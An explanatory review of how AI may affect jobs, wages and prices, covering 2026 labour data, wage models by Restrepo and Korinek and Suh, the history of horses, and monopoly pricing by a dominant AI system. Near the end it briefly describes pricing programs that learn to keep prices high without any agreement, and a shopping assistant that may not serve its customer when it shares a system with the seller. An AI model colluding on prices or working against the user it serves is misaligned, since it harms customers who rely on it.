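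AI does a larger known share of paid work in programming than in any other field. In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) also reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The main problem with these figures is that they count only code. Engineers still decide what to build and review the results, and a 45-fold increase in code does not mean a 45-fold increase in useful software. Anthropic also has an interest in reporting high figures.

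Models do worse without that supervision. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) tests them on code licensed from private companies, with tasks such as correcting bills and moving customers to a new system. The best model, Fable 5.1, completed 38.8%. The exact figure deserves little weight, because Specific Labs set only ten tasks and sells services in this field. But the result does show that AI can write nearly all of a company's code and still be unable to do most of its engineers' work alone.

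Cost also varies greatly between kinds of work. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any earlier transformative technology. But employers often want the newest model, which is expensive. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 isn't worth its price for many tasks, and they expect AI's effects to become even more uneven across the economy.

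### Robots and physical work

All of these tests take place on a computer. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He adds that this leaves out the physical world, dealing with people and most actual jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many. An electrician, for example, may write quotes and invoices on a computer, but she earns most of her money by doing electrical work in buildings.

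Machines already do a great deal of physical work where the surroundings are predictable. The International Federation of Robotics, in *World Robotics 2025*, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in factories, or roughly one for every 800 workers in the world. Most repeat a narrow set of movements. Driverless taxis, by contrast, do a whole job among people who behave unpredictably. Alphabet reported in April 2025 that its Waymo cars were making over 250,000 paid trips a week.

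Robots that can do many kinds of job are much less proven. The robot maker Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had loaded over 90,000 metal parts during 11 months at a BMW factory in South Carolina. They had done only that one task and had run for about 1,250 hours, less than a full-time employee works in a year. No test comparable to the Remote Labor Index has measured how often robots finish ordinary paid jobs in homes, in hospitals or on building sites.

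Even with excellent control software, robots could not replace people in most physical jobs until production grew enormously. Epoch AI thinks manufacturers could build at most about half a million humanoids a year before parts run short. At that rate, it would take about 74 years to build one for every hundred workers.

### Jobs and pay in 2026

Layoffs and unemployment were not rising in the United States in late November 2026, as they should have been if AI were putting large numbers of people out of work. Unemployment was 4%. New claims for unemployment benefit fell to 181,000 in the last week of the month, the lowest since 1969, according to International Business Times' *Jobs Were Expected to Climb by 86,000 in November. They Fell Instead* (2026).

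Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, and revisions took another 78,000 off the figures for September and October (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Economists disagreed about what this meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the jobs report "awesomely strong" because most people who want work already have it (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). The labour force had shrunk by a million in a year, so employers had fewer people to hire.

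Hourly wages rose by only 3% in a year when prices rose by 3.7%, which is hard to reconcile with Weinberg's reading, because employers usually have to pay more when workers are scarce. Weak demand for workers would explain the slow wage growth better. AI need not be the cause of that weak demand, though, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points to high interest rates and inflation.

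National totals could also hide an effect on a small group. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records to show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall in the same way, and pay changed little. The study compared workers within the same firms, so trouble at particular companies can't easily explain the result. A slump in technology hiring after the pandemic may still explain part of it.

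The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's more recent *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) finds that employment trends in an occupation are correlated with how much people use AI there to automate tasks, but not with how much they use it to assist their own work. The lab also tracks 12 broad signs that AI is transforming the economy, and as of May 2026 seven of them showed no evidence of it.

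In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time, but their earnings and hours did not change noticeably. The data end in 2024, before AI agents could do much work alone, so the study is better evidence about chatbots than about today's systems.

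Company accounts don't yet suggest widespread replacement of workers either. If firms were producing the same output with fewer people, their revenue per worker should be rising. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) reports that the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo looked at 493 large companies, excluding the seven biggest technology firms, and found that profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were flat.

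The labour share of income is the only broad measure that looks alarming, but it began falling long before AI did much paid work. It can also fall when profits grow quickly at a few companies while pay stays the same.

### Krugman's argument about data centres

AI could also lower the demand for labour before it can do anyone's job. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (October 2026), the economist Paul Krugman argued that investment in data centres lowers this demand without causing mass unemployment.

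To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose investors have $100 billion to spend. If they build houses, $60 billion goes to builders and other workers. If they build data centres, only $20 billion goes to workers, and most of the rest goes to the owners of chip designs, factories and power stations. Switching from houses to data centres therefore reduces demand for labour by $40 billion. Wages can then grow more slowly until other employers find it worthwhile to hire the builders who lose work. This leaves pay and labour's share of income lower than they would otherwise have been, with little change in unemployment.

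Krugman (2026), in *Technology, Capital and Skills*, recalls that David Ricardo dismissed worries about machinery in 1819 but had changed his mind by 1821. Ricardo reasoned that an employer who puts his capital into machines may have less left to pay workers.

In late 2026, American unemployment was low and pay was rising more slowly than prices, which fits this account fairly well. It also fits other accounts, since an unexpected rise in inflation cuts the value of wages that employers set earlier. Data centres also create jobs, and Rainey credits AI investment with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November, when construction added 8,000. Testing the argument would require knowing how much of the money would otherwise have gone into work that employs more people, and how much would not have been invested at all. The effect might also fade when the building boom ends, unless AI can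 do the work itself by then.

### What economists expect

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a four-sentence joint statement organised by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. According to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), the signatories warn that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They name large-scale job losses as a risk and big gains in living standards as an opportunity, and call for institutions that steer AI towards complementing people. The statement gives no probabilities, so people with very different forecasts could sign it, but it shows that many prominent economists now take the possibility of a very large economic effect seriously.

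Daron Acemoglu made the best-known case for a small effect on productivity in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would take over or assist within ten years (4.6%) by the average cost saving on those tasks (14.4%), which gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the whole decade.

The method is reasonable, but the answer depends almost entirely on the inputs, which Acemoglu took from studies of early models. If AI affected 30% of tasks and saved 40% on each, the same multiplication would give 12%. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index in under a year makes his estimate of the share of tasks affected look much too low. His stronger point is that a task counts only once employers find it profitable to hand over to AI.

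### Why ability can grow faster than its effect on jobs

A job doesn't disappear when AI takes over part of it. Suppose a programmer spends 60% of her week writing code and AI reduces that to almost nothing. She can then spend the whole week on the work AI can't do, such as deciding what to build, and produce two and a half times as much software. Her employer needs fewer programmers only if customers want less than two and a half times as much software at the lower price.

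Employers also tend to stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which affects young people first and barely changes national employment figures. In the Stanford lab's data, early-career workers made up 7.4% of employment in November 2022. Even a 13% fall across that group would have reduced total employment by less than 1%, and many of them work in less exposed occupations.

The effect on employment so far is a poor guide to what happens next, because the benefit to employers doesn't rise smoothly with AI's ability. Whether a model meets 65% or 82% of a task's requirements, a person still has to find and fix the rest. Once a model reliably meets all of them, the employer can hand the task over, as Epoch did with its charts. If many tasks reach that point within a year or two, employment could change much faster than it has so far. But if the last few requirements are the hardest, as the models'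 failures in judgement at Epoch suggest, scores could keep rising for years while people keep most of their jobs.

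## What people are paid when AI is better at every task

If AI systems could do every task better than any person, many economists would still expect people to find work, because of comparative advantage. They are probably right, but comparative advantage doesn't determine how much that work would pay. Economists who have modelled this disagree about whether most people would end up richer or poorer than they are now.

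### What comparative advantage guarantees

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economist Noah Smith imagines that a unit of compute can produce either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth only $200. It still makes sense to hire the human, because using the compute for the appointment would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering. Smith argues that this holds even if compute gets cheaper, because as long as its supply is limited, every use of AI displaces another, and people do the tasks for which using AI would be least valuable.

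This shows that both sides gain from trade while compute is scarce, but not what the doctor will earn. Suppose there are a thousand copies of Ana, the faster baker and sewer in the earlier example. Ben can't bake enough for all of them, so some of the copies must bake too. They give up half a shirt for each loaf they bake, so Ben's four loaves a day now trade for two shirts, a third of what a copy can sew in a day. If a copy costs $30 a day to run, Ben can't charge more than $10 a day.

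Whether Ben can live on $10 depends on what food and housing cost in an economy full of workers like Ana. The essay *AGI will not make labor worthless* defends the argument from comparative advantage, but accepts that the argument guarantees only that people will have work, not that they will earn enough to eat.

### Restrepo's model

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what would limit pay in a whole economy of this kind. He assumes that a finite amount of compute can do any kind of work, and that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. Compute here includes the energy and machinery that AI needs for physical jobs. The total amount of one kind of work, X, is then

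X = L + Q/α

where L is the amount people do, Q is the compute that AI uses on it, and α is the compute it takes to match one person. A high α can stand for work where the human touch matters. Restrepo argues that enough compute can make up for the lack of it, and asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor for that reason.

He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, which may include energy production, logistics and science, must expand for the economy to keep growing. The amount of supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality or judging court cases, can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows. Which work belongs to each kind depends on what people in the future want, so his examples are guesses.

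In the long run AI does some of every kind of bottleneck work, even the kinds in which people have a comparative advantage. Suppose an economy needs one delivery for every unit of energy. People make all the deliveries, 100 a day, and AI produces all the energy. Once AI can produce 10,000 units a day, 9,900 of them are useless without more deliveries, so some compute shifts to deliveries. David Ricardo's original theory of comparative advantage allows for this. With two countries and two goods, only one country has to specialise completely, and a very large country produces both goods and sets their relative price.

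At that point a worker is worth the compute she saves. If all work is bottleneck work, total output is

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is all the compute in the economy, H is the compute it would take to copy everybody's work, and A is what one unit of compute adds to output. A worker who would take α units to copy therefore earns A × α. Supplementary work can pay less than this but not more, because at any higher wage an employer would do better to use compute.

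If a unit of compute yields $1 a year and copying a worker takes 40,000 units, her wage can't rise above $40,000. Suppose the economy has ten times the compute needed to copy the whole workforce. Output per worker is then $440,000, of which she gets 9%. If compute grows to 10,000 times the amount needed, output per worker is about $400 million and labour's share is 0.01%, but she still earns $40,000. Who receives the rest depends on who owns the compute.

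If better algorithms cut the compute needed to replace her from 40,000 units to 400, and a unit is still worth $1, her wage can't exceed $400. Smith's argument is incomplete because her wage also depends on how much compute it takes to replace her, though he is right that compute always has some other valuable use.

The fall to $400 happens only if algorithms improve faster at her kind of work than at other kinds. If they improved a hundredfold at everything, each unit of compute would produce a hundred times as much and would be worth $100, so the limit would still be $40,000. A worker can partly protect herself from uneven progress by switching to whichever of the jobs she can do takes the most compute to copy, though someone with only one marketable skill can't.

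The limit can also rise if AI does scientific research, a possibility Restrepo adds to the model, because better technology makes each unit of compute more productive. If technology made everything ten times as productive, the $40,000 limit would become $400,000. Labour's share would still approach zero, because compute would also be growing.

### Whether average wages would rise

Restrepo concludes that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. If 1% of the workforce moved to a zone without AI and worked as before, they would produce what they used to produce. In an efficient economy, such a move can't raise total output, so they must already add at least that much where they are. In a competitive market, their pay equals what they add. Ben is in the same position because he can always eat his own four loaves.

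But "before AI" in this argument means an economy with no compute at all. Today's workers already use computers, which may have raised their pay. In *Discussion*, their published response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) say it is unclear whether workers would gain if today's partial automation became full automation. They cite research finding that wages have tended to fall when automation took over the most expert parts of a job.

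An earlier model shows how large the difference between the two comparisons could be. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide work into small tasks and assume that a unit of machinery and a unit of labour are equally productive at any task a machine can do. At the start, the economy has 4.6 units of machinery per unit of labour, and machines can do 61% of tasks. Labour is scarce because only people can do the rest, and these figures give a wage of about 1.4.

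If the amount of machinery stays the same, labour stops being scarce when machines can do 82% of tasks. The economy needs similar amounts of every task, so it spreads its 4.6 units of machinery and 1 unit of labour evenly across them. Machinery then covers 82% of the tasks and labour covers the other 18%. If machines can do more than that, some people have to do the same tasks as machines, and everybody's wage falls to what a unit of machinery earns, which is 0.5. Wages therefore fall by almost two-thirds while there are still tasks that only people can do.

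In this model, people working without machines would also earn 0.5. So Restrepo can be right that full automation leaves workers no worse off than they would be without machines, even though today's workers would take an enormous pay cut.

More investment can delay or reverse the fall in wages, because extra machinery makes the remaining human tasks scarce again. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages rise forever if automation is slow and there is always some harder task left. If AI can do every task after 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before then. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In a fourth simulation, AI takes over many tasks at once but the rest are hard to automate, and wages collapse but start to recover in about the ninth year. Like Restrepo, Korinek and Suh find that automating research could make wages grow again after a collapse.

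How soon wages would fall depends on where the economy is relative to the point at which wages peak. With Korinek and Suh's starting values and a fixed amount of machinery, wages peak when machines can do about 58% of tasks, and the economy starts just past that point. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that for a given amount of capital per worker, there is a labour share that maximises wages. They estimate that the actual share is above that level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, which means these economies have not yet reached the peak. Further automation should therefore raise wages there even as it reduces labour's share. They attribute 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. This is a good reason not to treat a fall in the labour share as proof that workers are losing.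 But the estimates describe economies from before AI agents, and an AI that kept taking over tasks would eventually push any economy past the peak unless investment kept up.

Pay may also depend on which employers survive. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which people are still better than AI at the tasks themselves, but AI firms coordinate so well that they become more productive per worker as they grow. Adding people to such a firm makes its coordination worse. Large AI firms undercut the human employers until those close, and wages fall to whatever people can get outside these firms. Even a small employer's offer may be what keeps wages up. The example uses invented numbers, so it shows only that wages could fall before AI is better at every task.

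Individual workers' pay could change much less smoothly than the average. If a shortage of compute limits automation, Restrepo finds that pay changes gradually and total wages rise throughout. If algorithms are the limit, pay can jump. Workers whose jobs AI can't yet do earn a premium, which disappears when it can. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, compares this premium to the pay of construction workers on American data centres, who earn about $81,800 a year, 32% more than those on other sites. The parallel is only a loose one, because a building boom would raise their pay whether or not AI could soon do their jobs.

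Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute will become abundant soon. They note that chips are improving more slowly, and cite a study of computer vision which estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. That study looked at systems built for particular tasks, whereas developers can spread the cost of a general model over thousands of tasks. Even if compute stayed expensive, that would only delay the limit on wages.

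### Competition for land and energy

The argument about a zone without AI assumes that compute and labour are the only scarce things. Ben can eat his own bread only if he can still get flour. Benzell and Fradkin discuss this weakness in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast on the paper. Benzell objects that a very powerful AI might use up the resources people in the zone would need to start.

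Restrepo expects AI to increase the supply of land and energy as well as the demand for them. He adds that even if the supply didn't increase, total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. But that total can rise while wages fall. If wages fell from 70 to 30 while rents rose from 30 to 120, the total would rise from 100 to 150, and a tenant with no property would be much poorer.

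Korinek and Suh find that wages rise forever in their most favourable scenario, where automation is slow, but not when they add a fixed resource such as minerals. If minerals receive 10% of national income, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25. Labour had stayed scarce because machinery kept growing, and the fixed resource limits how much machinery is worth building.

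Households could also bid up the price of land. Suppose a household earns $50,000 and spends $30,000 of it on goods that AI can make and $20,000 on rent. If the price of the goods halves and the household buys 50% more of them, it spends $22,500 on them and has $27,500 left for rent. If every household does the same and nobody can build more homes, rents rise by over a third. But if households buy two and a half times as many goods, each spends $37,500 on them and has only $12,500 left for rent, so rents fall. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) derives the general rule that automation raises the rent on scarce things exactly when it reduces real spending on automated goods. Nobody yet knows how much more people would buy, so cheaper goods could raise or lower the price of land.

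Smith sees competition for energy as the main way his argument could fail. Compute limits only AI, but people and AI both need energy, and the owners of AI might bid up energy prices until people couldn't afford fuel or even food. He gives the example of the Colorado River, where farms use most of the water and nearby households sometimes go short. He thinks most governments would step in before people starved. He also doubts that energy is the main limit on AI, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have hardly changed. But when he reposted the essay in his newsletter, Noahpinion, in 2026, he presented it as a case for laws that keep data centres from taking too much land and energy, so his optimism about jobs depends partly on politics.

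Wage forecasts differ widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the researcher Matthew Barnett put the odds of wages falling below subsistence at 33% within 20 years and 67% within a century. Benzell, after reading Restrepo, gave a 71% chance that average real wages a century after AGI would be higher than today's. The models can't settle this disagreement because the answer depends on the supply of land and energy, which has to be assumed in each model.

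### What happened to horses

Horses are the best-known case of a worker that technology made uneconomic. In what the economist John Horton calls the parable of the horse, the value of what a horse produced fell below the cost of its feed, and horses disappeared from the labour market. *Learning more from horse employment history* describes how demand for horses survived earlier technologies. In the 18th century a horse could pull about 50 times as much cargo along a canal as on a road, and some observers expected canals to put horses out of work, but trade grew so much that overall demand for horses held up. Railways then reduced the daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to one in about three years, but horses were still needed to carry goods to and from the stations, and the number working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Demand fell only after lorries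 and tractors arrived, and by 1960 the American horse population was 85% below its peak.

Comparative advantage did not stop tractors from replacing horses, and an example from the essay shows why. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer with one of each and three acres to plough should let the horse plough one acre, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn the farmer less than the horse costs to keep, it's better to sell the horse. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but that wasn't enough to make horses worth keeping. The author suggests in the comments that stabling, veterinary care and the farmer's own time had not become cheaper in the same way.

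*What about the horses* gives several reasons why people might do better than horses did. One is that engines were almost perfect substitutes for horses, meaning they were better by the same factor at every task, whereas AI is far ahead of people at some tasks and only a little ahead at others. This reason is weak, because the farmer in the example still sells the horse even though the tractor is five times as good at ploughing and ten times as good at hauling. Readers of the essay also replied that a factory can always build more engines, and that AI is even easier to copy. One of them estimated that a new human worker takes 20 years and about $300,000 to produce, and a new AI worker about 20 minutes.

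A better reason to think people won't be replaced as horses were is that people can use new technology. A farmer who learns to drive a tractor grows far more food, so farmers can still earn a living even though food is cheap. This protects people as long as their tools improve fast enough compared with machines that work without people. In a small model in the comments on the horse history, people can stay employed at a living wage if the two improve at similar enough rates. If tools for people improve by 1% or 2% a year and full automation improves by 10% or more, it eventually becomes more profitable to put all new investment into the machines.

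Unlike horses, people also have votes and property. They can tax AI or own shares in it, and spend the income on one another's work. These differences seem to matter more than any difference in skill, but no law of economics guarantees them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* similarly notes that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before, and that nothing ensures there will be as many jobs as people who want one.

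### Goods valued because a person made them

Some human work may survive for the same reason that horses kept jobs such as racing and pony rides, most of which require an actual horse. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the analyst Ben Thompson expects people to keep wanting things because another person made them. He thinks listeners enjoy a podcast partly for its host's mistakes, and that plentiful AI art will make human art more valuable. Restrepo's limit on wages doesn't apply if no amount of compute can produce what the buyer wants. Thompson and colleagues give sport as the clearest case, since people watch athletes partly for the human struggle.

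The economist Alex Imas described some experimental evidence for this preference in a June 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. In one experiment, people bid real money for an art print, and they bid much more if they believed a person had made it and it was the only one. When the researchers said there were 500 copies, bids for the human print fell sharply, while bids for the AI print didn't change. The first result supports Ben Thompson's view, but the second suggests that much of the extra value comes from a feeling of connection with one artist, which is hard to sell in large quantities.

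Imas thinks the preference for human involvement extends well beyond art. A patient might accept AI for every part of a doctor's job except delivering the diagnosis, and that one part could keep the doctor employed. In his essay *What will be scarce?* (MIT FutureTech, 2026), he points to Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. One chain's change of strategy is weak evidence, especially since customers may have wanted better seats and quicker service as much as human company. Imas says nobody has collected the data needed to show how much people would pay to keep a person involved.

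If people spend 10% of all income on human work, labour's share is 10%, however large the economy gets. Even a small share of a much larger economy can be worth a lot. If output grew a hundredfold while labour's share fell from 60% to 1%, total pay would still rise by two-thirds.

The economist Phil Trammell, in the same interview, expects the share to become negligible. He imagines a Mongolian economist centuries ago who foresaw great advances in automation. This economist might have predicted that people would soon have all the yurts, yogurt and horses they wanted, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found new things to buy, and singers still get a tiny share of spending. AI could invent goods faster than people tire of the old ones. Trammell's example seems to be a direct reply to the main argument, though he allows that it could go either way.

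### Checking what AI produces

People might also earn a living by checking that AI has done what they wanted. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that getting AI to do a task becomes cheaper as compute does, but checking the result depends on human time and experience, which don't get cheaper in the same way. They expect checking to become the scarce part of production as AI produces more, and the people who can do it, or who will accept liability for the result, to earn more.

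They also describe three ways this work could disappear. Beginners learn to judge work by doing it, so if AI takes the junior jobs, there will be fewer experts later. The fall in employment among young workers in exposed occupations would have this effect if it lasted. Experts can also earn money by turning what they know into training data, which helps build their replacements. Finally, companies can cheaply have AI check AI, but similar models tend to miss the same mistakes, as Anthropic's two shop agents did with the onion contract.

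Catalini and colleagues worry most about tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, because a company can profit from leaving them unchecked while others bear the risk. If they are right, a shortage of checkers may lead to less checking instead of higher pay. Checking looks like a good source of work for people today, when an AI judge accepts nearly three times as many freelance projects as human judges do. But checking is also a task, so this work looks much less secure once AI is better at every task. People would then keep it only where customers or courts insisted that a person be accountable for the result.

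### Jobs reserved for people

A society can also decide to reserve certain jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there are enough of them, labour stays scarce and wages can keep growing even when AI could do everything. Benzell gives an example from Jewish law, in which a family redeems its firstborn son by paying five silver shekels to a member of the priestly line. AI can't receive that payment unless a rabbi allows it. The example supports his claim that labour's share of income won't reach exactly zero, but most people could not make a living this way unless such rituals were far more numerous.

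Some of these rules might be hard to keep. Korinek and Suh cite earlier work by Korinek and Juelfs, who argue that if AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, people might no longer accept leaving verdicts to humans. A robot might also pass for a human priest, perhaps by making a few deliberate mistakes. Buyers who want human work would also have trouble telling it from imitations.

The larger difficulty with reserving work for people is the cost. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible, in a world where AI could otherwise do everything within 20 years. The government doesn't need to intervene until year 14, but from then on it holds automation back, and wages grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first, but eventually the economy gives up almost 100% of what it could have produced. Long before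 then, it would be cheaper to let AI do the work and pay people anyway, if the owners of the compute could be made to share the proceeds. A country that reserved most of its work for people would also fall far behind any rival that did not.

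## How a single buyer and seller changes prices and wages

Restrepo's model, like most models of pay after AI, assumes that many owners of AI compete. Competition pushes the price of what AI makes down towards its cost and a worker's pay up towards the value of the compute she saves. If one system did most of the selling and hiring, neither would happen automatically. Economists call a market with one seller a monopoly and a market with one buyer a monopsony. Nobody has observed an economy that is both at once, so the examples below apply standard theory to invented numbers.

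### One price for everybody, or a price for each customer

Suppose an AI system can prepare a tax return at a cost of $10, and ten customers each want one. The first customer values it at $100, the second at $90, and so on down to $10. Competing suppliers would drive the price towards $10, and the first customer would gain about $90. A monopolist that has to charge everyone the same price makes its largest profit, $250, by charging $60 and serving five customers.

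That leaves a little room for human workers. If an accountant offers to do one return for $35 and takes one of the five customers, the monopolist still makes $200 from the other four. To undercut her, it would have to charge everybody just under $35, which would bring in seven customers but only about $175, so it keeps its old price. With two such accountants, it would make only $150 at the old price, so it would make more by undercutting them.

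A monopolist that can set a price for each customer doesn't face this choice. It can offer the accountant's customer a price of $34 and still charge the keenest customer $99, as long as that customer can't easily find an accountant too. Without human rivals it would make almost $450, which is everything the customers stood to gain. It would also serve four customers who can't afford the single price of $60, though they would gain almost nothing. The accountant's offer saves her customer money but earns her nothing, and once she leaves the trade, the monopolist can raise that customer's price too.

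Real sellers don't know exactly what each customer would pay, but they may still capture most of the gains from trade. In one case calculated in *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* (2025), a seller with personalised prices gets at least 95% of those gains, even under a rule against discrimination that keeps it from taking everything, compared with less than 40% if it charges everyone the same price. Cruder forms of price discrimination, such as student discounts, can benefit customers as a whole. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (2026) shows that market data can sometimes reveal whether they gained or lost. Resale also limits personalised pricing of goods, because someone who gets a cheap kettle can sell it to a neighbour, but it doesn't limit the pricing of services that can't be resold, such as a medical diagnosis.

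### Whether expensive AI protects workers

A monopolist's high prices might partly protect the wages of people who compete with AI. *The Price of Intelligence* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2025) estimates this effect for 525 American occupations in turn, assuming that AI can do the work for half of what people cost. Human and AI work are interchangeable in the model, so a worker's wage equals the price of the AI. A profit-maximising firm would at first charge about 32% more than its costs. Someone who used to earn $30 an hour would then earn $19.80, compared with $15 if AI suppliers competed. As people leave the occupation, the firm has fewer rivals and its markup rises to 50%.

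Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, also find that monopoly slows the fall in pay for workers whom AI can replace, because a monopolist produces less AI. In their simplest simulation, a price 44% above cost makes these workers' pay 20% higher than under competition. But total output is lower, and so is the pay of the people who build AI. If the government shared out the gains through taxes, every group of workers would be better off with competition.

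Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, describe a case where monopoly does not protect workers, and those displaced suffer a "double harm". In their model, a firm either automates a job completely or keeps people in it. Workers displaced by AI crowd into other work, which lowers pay there. If the supplier then raises the price of AI, everything made with AI gets more expensive, but no jobs come back until the price is high enough that firms prefer to hire people. Low wages do limit how much the supplier can charge, because they make people a cheaper alternative to AI.

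The disagreement is about how employers automate. A higher price for AI raises the pay of the remaining workers if people and AI do the same job side by side, but if AI does the whole job, its price can rise a lot without helping anyone who used to do it. An economy run by one system would look more like the second case. Athey and Scott Morton also assume that the supplier's profits go abroad, which is roughly right if a system's owner spends little of its profits where its customers live.

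### The only employer

Suppose a worker saves the system $30 of compute a day. Competing employers would bid her wage up towards $30, which is Restrepo's limit. If there is only one employer and she could get just $5 a day without the job, it can pay her slightly more than $5 and keep almost $25.

As with prices, the effect on wages depends largely on whether everyone gets the same terms. Suppose five workers would each save the employer $30 of compute, and the least they would accept is $5, $10, $15, $20 and $25. A sole employer that has to pay everyone the same wage keeps the most by offering $15, which lets it hire three of them and keep $45. If it can set each wage separately, it hires all five and keeps almost $75, because it pays each worker little more than the least they would accept. All five then have jobs but gain little from working.

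A minimum wage is unusually effective in this situation. If it is set at $25, the employer still profits from hiring all five workers, so both pay and employment rise. A union could also raise wages if it could withhold everybody's work. But neither could keep wages above $30 for long, because the employer would use compute instead.

An AI monopolist can also increase its sales through hiring. In Jackson and Kanik's model, it gains by employing extra workers whom AI could replace, because this leaves fewer of them for other firms, which then buy more AI.

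### Prices and wages set by algorithm

Companies already have some of the means to set prices this way. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes a test of the grocery delivery service Instacart, in which 437 volunteers in four cities put the same items in their baskets. Nearly three-quarters of the items had more than one price. Gardner and Gedye (2026), who present the same results, add that the volunteers shopped at the same time from the same store and that Instacart had bought an AI price-testing company in 2022. Fortune (2025) reports that Instacart then ended its price-testing programme, which was meant to help retailers learn what customers would pay. The test can't show whether Instacart used personal data to decide who saw higher prices.

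*NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) says that many people believe surveillance pricing is common but that public evidence is limited. It describes a reporter who found cheaper New York hotel rooms by making his browser appear to be in Phoenix instead of San Francisco, and a whistleblower who said that a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered nine companies, including Uber and Walmart, to explain how they use personal data to charge some customers more and to pay some workers less.

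Governments have tried to regulate personalised pricing through disclosure rules and bans. An FTC proposal described by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) would require many companies to disclose that a price is personalised and on what basis, without making the practice illegal. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) argue in *Personalised Pricing* that European data protection law already requires disclosure and prior consent for the most controversial forms, though they found no sign that companies complied. In their surveys, most people thought online price discrimination was unfair and wanted a ban. New York's city council voted for a ban in November 2026, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation and exceptions for genuine discounts. Seattle and several states have passed similar laws.

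Disclosure and consent mainly help customers who can buy from somebody else. A ban could work even with one seller, who would have to return to a single price. In the tax return example, the five keenest customers would save $100 in total, and the accountant might get her client back. However, the four customers who can't pay $60 would lose the service, so a ban is not clearly good for people with little money.

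Having several sellers doesn't guarantee low prices either. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which separate pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and a study that found the same among German petrol stations. One explanation is that the programs stop experimenting too early to find that a lower price would be more profitable. A company that sells AI agents to competing firms could also profit from agents that are good at keeping prices high. The two airlines that rent the same model might then charge monopoly fares without any agreement between them.

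Customers could use AI to resist high prices. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which a shopping assistant skews its recommendations to force a monopolist to lower its prices. This works only if the assistant serves the customer, which it may not do if the assistant and the shop are both copies of a single dominant system.

### Whether people could trade among themselves

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as in a world without AI, but this assumes that they are paid what their work adds. A sole employer could pay them less. The least it could pay is what they could earn by leaving, and this limit applies even if nobody leaves.

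People without jobs could, in principle, bake, build and nurse for one another as they did before. The system's goods might be far cheaper than theirs, but people with nothing to sell to the system or its owner couldn't buy them. However, a baker needs flour, and a farmer needs land, diesel, fertiliser and spare parts for her tractor, as well as courts that will protect her harvest and enforce her contracts. If the system makes all the tractors and won't sell her one, she has to farm as people did before tractors, and may be much poorer than she was before AI.

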